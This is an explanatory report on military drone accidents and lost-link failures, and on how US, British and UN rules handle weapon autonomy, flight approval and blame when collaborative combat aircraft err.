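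The failure was again in flight autonomy, this time in the part meant to fly the aircraft when the operator could not. The Navy restricted Fire Scout operations and changed the software. It first expected to resume flights in early September, but Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) gives the date as 20 September and says the flights moved to Yuma, Arizona. Yuma is far from Washington, so a software error there was much less likely to send a helicopter towards the capital.

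### The Reaper that its own side shot down

Early on 13 September 2009, the crew of a Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan lost what the Air Force calls positive control. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains this as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it control inputs. The Reaper continued on a course that would take it out of the country towards Tajikistan. According to The Register, this aircraft, too, had failed to follow its lost-link procedures.

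The crew could do little except keep trying to reconnect. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, commanders sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield, and a spokesman said they ordered it to engage only "after exhausting all options". The article calls this the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone.

The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* states only that a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring down the Reaper, which hit a mountainside, and that there were no reports of civilian injuries. Leaked Pentagon documents later gave more detail. The F-15E's missile destroyed the Reaper's engine, then the controllers regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the aircraft into a remote mountain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*.

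None of these accounts explains why the link failed, why it came back, or what the Air Force changed afterwards. The evidence shows little more than that the link failed and that the lost-link routine probably did too.

A fighter is an unreliable backup because it has to be close enough to find the aircraft and reach it before the border. The F-15E also had an easy target, since the Reaper was slow and apparently flying a steady course. A stealthy combat jet moving at 600 mph would be much harder to catch.

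### Okhotnik over Ukraine

The S-70 Okhotnik is a fighter-sized Russian combat drone designed to work with the crewed Su-57. On 5 October 2024, videos appeared of two aircraft leaving white trails high over Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The Aviationist's *Insane Videos Show The Moment A Russian S-70 UCAV Is Shot Down* (2024) describes a third streak coming from the rear aircraft and hitting the one in front. The wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory, about 20 km from the front line.

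The wreckage is good evidence that the aircraft was an Okhotnik. It also contained munitions, including part of a glide bomb, which Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, takes as a sign that the drone was on a combat operation. Jennings says the shooter appeared to be a crewed Russian aircraft, but that the video does not positively identify it as an Su-57. On the first day, a local Ukrainian official said that Ukrainian forces had shot down a Russian warplane, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*. The later reports of a Russian shooter fit the footage better, but neither government had officially confirmed them when BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* appeared.

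The reason for the shot has to be inferred. Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials as saying that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort destroyed it for safety. The bomb makes an ordinary test flight less likely, although Russia may have been testing the drone in combat. Analysts told the BBC that the Russians had most likely lost control, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and destroyed the drone to keep it out of enemy hands. This explanation is plausible, but no public flight data show whether the link, the navigation or something else failed first.

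The role of the fighter's pilot is uncertain too. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, suggested that the Su-57 was relaying signals from a ground base to extend the drone's range. If so, the pilot may have been close enough to see the drone but had no working command to send it, which would have left firing a missile as the only means of control. Shooting the drone down didn't keep its secrets safe, because Ukrainian investigators soon reached the wreckage.

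If the drone had a self-destruct system, it either failed or nobody used it. A system that needs a radio command is useless without the link, but one that triggers automatically could destroy a healthy aircraft during an ordinary interruption of the link. Russia has not said what it changed after losing the drone.

### Why a preset response can be wrong in combat

A lost link in peacetime is usually an accident, and the aircraft is safest back at base. But an enemy may cause the loss deliberately in wartime, and may want the aircraft to carry out its planned response.

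| Step | What it protects against in peacetime | What can go wrong in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Unnecessary returns | The aircraft flies deeper into enemy air defences |
| Climb | Hills and short radio range | More enemy radars can detect it |
| Return | Wandering into civil traffic | The route may cross a missile battery that has moved, or friendly gunners may mistake the aircraft for an attacker |
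| Circle | Landing before the crew has reconnected | The aircraft becomes a predictable target |
| Land | Losing the aircraft | The runway may have craters, or other aircraft may need it |
| End the flight | Running out of fuel over a town | The enemy may recover the wreck and its weapons |

Jamming creates the biggest problem. If every drone returns to base when it loses its link, an enemy with a strong enough transmitter can send them all away without firing a missile. The crewed fighters then lose their escorts when they need them most. Jammers often interfere with satellite navigation as well, which can leave a drone unable to work out its position and find its way back.

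The aircraft can instead finish its task without the link. That makes jamming less useful to the enemy, but the aircraft then acts on old instructions. A supply helicopter might deliver ammunition to a position that friendly troops left ten minutes earlier. The consequences are less serious for a reconnaissance drone, where the worst result is usually a lost aircraft and useless pictures, and much more serious for an armed drone.

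Planners can set different responses to lost contact for different parts of a flight. A drone might turn back if it loses contact before the front line, but continue scouting for ten minutes if it has already crossed. This helps, but every extra rule has to work with the others. With four phases of flight, three fuel levels, and weapons either aboard or gone, planners already have 24 cases to check. A fighter pilot would also have to remember which response applied to each drone.

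A runtime assurance monitor could at least enforce a hard boundary, such as a border or the edge of a capital's airspace, whether or not the link is working. The Fire Scout's software fault would have mattered less with such a monitor aboard. But a monitor cannot determine whether a jammer or a loose connector caused a lost link, and the best response may depend on the cause.

### YFQ-42A: an error below the mission software

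General Atomics' YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. The company's *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) reported no injuries. The aircraft was a total loss. Six weeks later, its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

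The YFQ-42A's autopilot was new. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, Trimble quotes David Alexander, the president of General Atomics, as saying that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The new autopilot had to handle snap turns without overloading the jet, and it had made "like 43 flights".

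Trimble calls it a non-linear inversion autopilot. Such an autopilot contains equations for how the aircraft responds to its controls, and works backwards through them. It starts with the motion it has to produce and calculates the control movements that should produce it. One set of equations can therefore cover slow and fast flight, but the result depends on having the right figures for the aircraft. If the centre of gravity is a distance Δx from where the equations place it, the lift creates an unexpected turning force of about

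M = lift × Δx.

A hypothetical five-tonne jet needs about 49,000 newtons of lift in level flight, so an error of 10 centimetres in its centre of gravity would produce a pitching moment of 4,900 newton-metres. If the jet had a pitching moment of inertia of 10,000 kg m² and nothing countered that moment, the nose would pitch about 14 degrees in the first second. A real autopilot measures the motion and corrects some of the error, but just after take-off the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

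The company has not said whether the autopilot started with a wrong figure, such as the amount of fuel, or miscalculated the balance from correct figures. A ground crew might catch a wrong input before take-off by comparing the software's figures with the loading sheet, but they would miss a calculation error that occurred only in the air.

The public accounts also leave out what the operators saw and whether they sent any commands. The operators would have had very little time, because a jet 300 feet up and sinking at 50 feet per second hits the ground in six seconds. Any order to turn or climb would also have gone through the faulty autopilot.

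The autopilot is part of flight autonomy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, so the crash is not evidence against the "AI pilot" that other companies supply. But it exposes a weakness in the plan to put safety limits around mission software, because a monitor that rejects a dangerous mission command still needs the autopilot to fly the escape manoeuvre. If the autopilot has the wrong value for the aircraft's balance, the escape can fail too.

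General Atomics changed the software, technical authorities approved the change, and flights resumed on 20 May, the day before the announcement, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. Col. Timothy Helfrich said the response supported the Air Force's policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That is reasonable with nobody aboard and an airport in the desert. But a rare fault could easily go unseen in 43 flights. A fault that occurred once in 100 flights on average would have about a 65% chance of not appearing.

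### Who investigates

The US Air Force usually runs two investigations after a serious accident. A safety board works in confidence so that witnesses will speak freely, and an accident investigation board writes a public report. US law bars courts from using that report's opinion about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution over the accident. Engineers can therefore learn from the published cause, but it does not settle who is liable.

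These public reports cover uncrewed aircraft as well as crewed ones, but they can take a long time. The Air Force released its report on the Predator that went missing in May 2009 a little over four months later. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ABBREVIATED ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2025) announced a report on a Reaper that had crashed in Africa more than 16 months earlier. The Marine Corps does its own command investigations. It posted a redacted report on a 2024 crash of a crewed helicopter to its freedom of information website, according to 3rd Marine Aircraft Wing's *Third MAW completes February 2024 CH-53E mishap investigation*.

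The Air Force and General Atomics investigated the YFQ-42A crash together. No full report appeared to be public by early December 2026, eight months after the crash, so the published explanation comes from company statements, Alexander's interview and Air Force comments. The Air Force may not have been required to publish a report, since the jet was still in development and flying from a company airport. It may still publish one, given how long the Reaper report took.

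A crewed Air Force T-38 trainer crashed in Alabama the same spring, on 12 May 2026, and the service published its full report on 30 October. AVweb's *Missed Maintenance Check Cited in T-38 Accident* describes how investigators traced the crash to a loose part, then to an inspection that mechanics had skipped, and then to the supervisors and quality inspectors who could have noticed. The YFQ-42A explanation gives only the immediate cause, an error in the autopilot. A full report could also explain how the error got there and why ground tests missed it.

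It would also be more credible than a joint review by the manufacturer and its customer. General Atomics was competing for a production contract that the Air Force expected to award by the end of September, and the Air Force wanted to keep the programme moving. Outsiders have no way to check the software fix, though it may well be sound.

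## United States rules on weapon release and flight approval

A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's balance, and by December another had fired a missile. The US military reviews the risks of flight and weapon use separately. Airworthiness officials decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly, while other officials decide whether its weapons allow enough human judgment over the use of force. An aircraft can pass one review and fail the other, since a jet that flies safely may still attack a friendly aircraft.

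The weapons rules depend mainly on who selects the target. The same missile shot may or may not need a senior review, depending on what the pilot approved. The flight rules are harder to apply to new software because they were written for programs whose behaviour engineers can trace to a written requirement.

### Human judgment over the use of force

The main weapons policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It covers armed aircraft with or without people aboard, whether or not their software uses machine learning. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, so a Black Hawk delivering ammunition does not need approval under the directive, however autonomously it flies.

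The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

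People can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. A commander might study an area, conclude that only enemy tanks are there, and launch a weapon to hunt them for ten minutes. Nobody would approve the individual strikes, but the commander would still have judged where, when and against what to use force. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the earlier version of the policy neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version also does neither.

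Some of the directive's other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or request more input. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to turn its functions off. Testers must try it against opponents who adapt. The risk of hitting the wrong target must be "acceptable" rather than as low as possible, since a weapon could achieve the lowest risk by never firing. The directive leaves officials to decide what level is acceptable.

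### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense sorts weapons into the categories below. Operator-supervised weapons are a type of autonomous weapon.

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do once the weapon is active | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks one target or a specific group | Varies, and may be nothing after launch | Not required |
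| Operator-supervised autonomous | The software | Stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | The software | Possibly nothing | Required, except for some non-lethal uses against equipment |

Just Security roughly matches the first two categories to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. The match is only rough because a semi-autonomous weapon can do almost everything except select the target. It can find and identify potential targets, rank the targets the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target.

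For weapons that need senior review, three officials must approve the project before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials review the weapon again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check the risk to people and things that are not targets, the test results, the legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. Tests and experiments do not count as fielding, so they do not trigger the second review.

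The defensive exemptions exist because an incoming missile may leave no time for approval. A supervised weapon can protect a base or a crewed aircraft from a sudden or massed attack without senior review, as long as it targets equipment and not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, but without the limits to "local" defence and "time-critical" attacks. A CCA shooting down a missile aimed at itself would clearly qualify. The exemption would be much harder to justify for a CCA that fires at a fighter 40 miles away because the fighter might threaten it later, but the text does not clearly rule this out.

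The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not remove the requirements for human judgment and a separate legal review. A law summarised in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and to give the reason and expected duration.

Critics and supporters agree that the 2023 revision changed the procedure more than the limits. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to help with reviews, but no major new restrictions. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the policy did not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and asked for transparent reviews and few waivers. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are unless they learn which weapons failed.

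### The overdue update

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have finished an update without announcing it.

The US military revised a related document, its targeting doctrine, in April 2026 without announcing the change or publishing the text, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A chapter on the future anticipates moving from systems in which people initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements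 are compatible because the chapter describes what may come and the official described current practice, but the doctrine gives some idea of what the update might say.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A new mission program for a CCA could then need its own review even if the jet and the missile stayed the same.

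### The CCA missile firings

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the target as "digital", so presumably no real aircraft was targeted. The test followed flights with inert missiles and simulations to check that the jet carried out operators' commands correctly. Singsit (2026), in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, reported on 2 December that the YFQ-42, the other Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), had fired the same type of missile.

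The Air Force says that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides on weapon release. A general involved in the programme added that the aircraft could then carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are consistent if the pilot chooses the target and the limits, and the software then carries out the firing sequence within those limits.

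The Air Force has not published the attack sequence, but it plausibly starts with the pilot selecting one enemy aircraft on the display and approving an attack. The drone would then fly to a good firing position and launch a missile. The missile would head for the target's predicted position, using updates from the drone, then switch on its own radar and home in.

A missile that finds its target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous, but the crew must follow procedures that maximize the chance that its radar will detect only the selected target when it switches on. If updates on the target's position stop ten seconds before then, an aircraft flying at 600 mph could be anywhere within 2.7 km of its last known position. If a friendly jet is in the same area, the missile may lock on to it instead.

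The firings are good evidence that both jets can launch a missile. They are weaker evidence about human control, because with a digital target the pilot doesn't have to work out whether the symbol on the display represents an enemy, which is the hardest part of the job. The Air Force's promise is a programme policy, and Directive 3000.09 would allow a later CCA to select its own targets if senior officials approved.

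### How the category changes with the approval

The table varies what an F-22 pilot might approve. It applies the 2023 definitions to hypothetical missions.

| What the pilot approves | Category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One identified enemy aircraft | Semi-autonomous | The pilot selected it |
| A particular flight of four enemy aircraft | Semi-autonomous | The four form a specific target group |
| Any enemy fighter in an area for 20 minutes, with a working link | Operator-supervised autonomous | The software selects targets, but the pilot can stop it |
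| The same area, with attacks continuing if the link fails | Autonomous without supervision | The software selects targets and nobody can stop it |
| One identified aircraft, with the link failing before the shot | Semi-autonomous | The pilot had already selected the target |

An area approval is in a different category because the pilot approves a description and leaves the software to find whatever matches it. Under the directive, a general class of targets, such as a particular model of aircraft, is not a specific target group. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person operating such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, when or where.

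Supervision is useful only if the pilot can intervene in time. A missile averaging 2,400 mph reaches an aircraft 20 miles away in 30 seconds. A pilot who needs 15 seconds to turn to the drone's display has 15 seconds left to recognise a mistake and cancel the attack, assuming it can be cancelled after launch. That may not be enough time if two drones fire at once.

Approval to attack a group of targets can go out of date. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm launched against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance had detected 20 minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may search for the individual tanks. Aircraft scatter much faster. If a pilot selects four jets and the software tracks them throughout, the pilot's selection still holds. If the software loses them and then attacks four jets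 of the same type, it has made a new selection.

Approval to attack one aircraft can also outlast the reason for it. Suppose the link fails and the drone fires a minute later, when the target has moved ten miles. The pilot may have learned in that minute that the aircraft is friendly, but cannot tell the drone. The directive's limits on time and area provide some protection if planners make each approval expire quickly. Once it expires, a drone with no link cannot receive more input, so it has to break off.

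The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which the current directive replaced, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from attacking targets that an operator had not already selected after communications were lost. The 2023 text omits this rule, but a weapon designed to make such an attack would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous, so it would need senior review.

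A weapon's category depends on its intended use and does not change from one flight to the next. A CCA with both a single-target mode and an area mode would need senior review even if pilots hardly ever used the area mode. Some weapons are technically able to select targets but count as semi-autonomous because policy and operating procedures restrict their use. On a CCA, the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous use might be one software setting. Commanders in the field may not change how such a weapon is used without approval, but that rule works only if the Air Force controls who can alter the setting and records any changes.

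### Approval to fly

The Defense Department's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, lists criteria for many parts of an aircraft's design, including its structure, engines, flight controls, software and carriage of weapons. Engineers on each project choose the criteria that apply and agree with the airworthiness authority on what evidence will show that each one is met. An uncrewed jet needs no ejection seat, for example, but its engineers have to show that it behaves safely after losing its control link.

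Flight approval covers a particular configuration flown within stated limits, so new software or a different missile load can require new evidence. The Air Force can allow limited flying before the evidence is complete if an official accepts the remaining risk. An uncrewed prototype flying over empty desert is a good candidate for this.

Under MIL-STD-882, the standard for system safety, engineers work out that risk by listing the hazards and rating each for severity and likelihood. In the edition that Directive 3000.09 cites, a death or a loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic, the highest severity category, so destroying a military jet will usually count as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. Engineers first try to remove each hazard or reduce it through design, then turn to safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Relying on a trained pilot to notice that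 a drone is behaving abnormally is therefore among the weakest protections under the standard.

An official must formally accept any risk that remains. The project's manager can accept lower risks, while the highest go to the service's top acquisition official. This leaves a record of who knew about a hazard and still approved the flight.

Engineers cannot easily assign software a failure probability, because a program does not wear out and will repeat the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur. The standard instead classifies software by how much control it has and how bad the result of an error could be. Software that could cause a catastrophe with nothing able to intervene needs the most thorough checks, including analysis of its design and code. An independent safeguard such as runtime assurance can reduce how much depends on the main program.

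### Learned and frequently updated software

A trained network's behaviour comes from its parameters, so analysing its code reveals little about how it will fly. A common check on ordinary software is whether the tests have run every line at least once. A network may run nearly every line on its first input, so passing this check would be almost meaningless.

Flight testing alone cannot fill the gap. To show with 95% confidence that mission software causes fewer than one fatal accident per million flight hours, the Air Force would need about three million hours without a fatal accident caused by the software. A fleet of 1,000 CCAs, each flying 200 hours a year, would take 15 years to fly that many hours.

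Software updates make this much worse. If the Air Force changed the software every month, each version would fly about 16,700 hours across the fleet. Even a month without accidents would support only a claim of fewer than one accident per 5,600 hours, which is about three times the Gray Eagle's average rate for serious accidents. Engineers can reuse some evidence from earlier versions, but they need good reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, which is hard to show for a retrained network.

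Separating mission software from flight software reduces this retesting, but it makes the boundary between the two critical to safety. Engineers would have to show that no mission program could get a dangerous command across that boundary or slow the flight computer down.

After a weapon's first operational tests, the Department of Defense requires engineers to check that changes have not weakened its critical safety features. The rule that new operating states must be retested is harder to apply to a trained network. Testers can spot a new mode in hand-written software that has modes such as "search" and "attack". But retraining a network may change what it does in "attack" without adding a mode, so testers who look only for new modes could miss an important change.

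MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. It would cover autopilot code that a programmer wrote with a chatbot, but it does not explain how to verify a trained network that flies the aircraft. The White House memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, or by about 3 October. These methods may help, although the memorandum requires their publication only "where appropriate".

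The Pentagon may also lack the staff to apply its guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring to be in place before a reviewed weapon enters service, so the officials' uncertainty is worrying.

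### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over it. The title compares this person, who shields the technology and the organisation behind it from blame, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to the automation that had left them out of practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

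A CCA could put a pilot in the same position. Suppose the mission software labels a friendly jet as hostile and the F-22 pilot, busy with another threat, approves the attack. The log would record the pilot's approval. It might not record that the software's previous labels had long been correct, which would have encouraged automation bias. Months earlier and far from the cockpit, engineers had chosen how certain the software had to be before it displayed "hostile", and officials had accepted its error rate.

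The opposing view is that the military remains responsible even when software is part of the decision chain. Department of Defense policy requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Under the department's ethical principles, personnel are responsible for the development and deployment of AI as well as its use. A commander who sends a drone into an area full of civilians, knowing that its software cannot recognise them, is culpable for that decision whatever the pilot later approves.

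The June 2026 memorandum emphasises the chain of command, and the Council on Foreign Relations reads it as placing accountability for AI there. However, the memorandum's sentence on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting civil liberties and privacy. The memorandum does not settle who is responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. Just Security considers this unclear even for a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation that later scattered.

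Elish's argument helps explain how blame can go wrong, but it is less useful for predicting how often this happens, because she worked from selected cases. Some investigations do look beyond the nearest person. The investigation into the T-38 crash of May 2026 went from a loose part to the supervisors and inspectors who could have caught it. Investigations can also go too far in excusing the nearest person. A pilot who had clear evidence that a jet was friendly, and enough time to check, should not escape blame because the software made the first mistake.

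The argument that commanders remain accountable is weaker in practice than in theory. Senior reviews and risk acceptances identify the officials who approved a system, but the public seldom sees these records. Accepting a one-in-a-thousand risk also feels different from causing the accident. A fair investigation of a mistaken CCA attack would need to establish what the pilot's display showed, how long the pilot had, and whether refusing was a realistic option. It would need the same detail about the officials, including what they had learned from tests about false labels. If the Air Force records only the pilot's button press, the pilot will probably get most of the blame.

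### Britain's approach

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, came into use in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, from office software to weapons, whereas US Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons whether or not it uses AI. A hand-coded program that selects targets would come under the US directive, but might fall outside JSP 936 if officials did not regard it as AI.

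JSP 936 requires each of the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, who answers for how the organisation applies the rules. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. Britain has said that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, while the Pentagon keeps a procedure for approving them.

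The bigger difference is in flight safety. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. After a highly critical official review, Britain created the Military Aviation Authority, whose rules make named "duty holders" personally accountable for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. A duty holder who thinks a software update is too dangerous can ground the aircraft. These rules make it harder for an organisation to leave all the responsibility with the person in the cockpit, although they do not make a trained network any easier to verify.

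### The UN talks

International law already applies to autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever software they use. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether to add rules specific to these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers.

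The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Governments agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons but did not agree on whether it would be binding. A group of experts will make recommendations on that, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October vote in a UN committee, where 163 states supported negotiating an instrument.

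The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The talks therefore put no new limit on CCAs for now.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A CCA that fires only at an aircraft its pilot has selected would probably be unaffected. Letting it attack any enemy fighter in an area would be much more contentious, partly because negotiators would have to decide whether firing at a crewed fighter counts as targeting a person.
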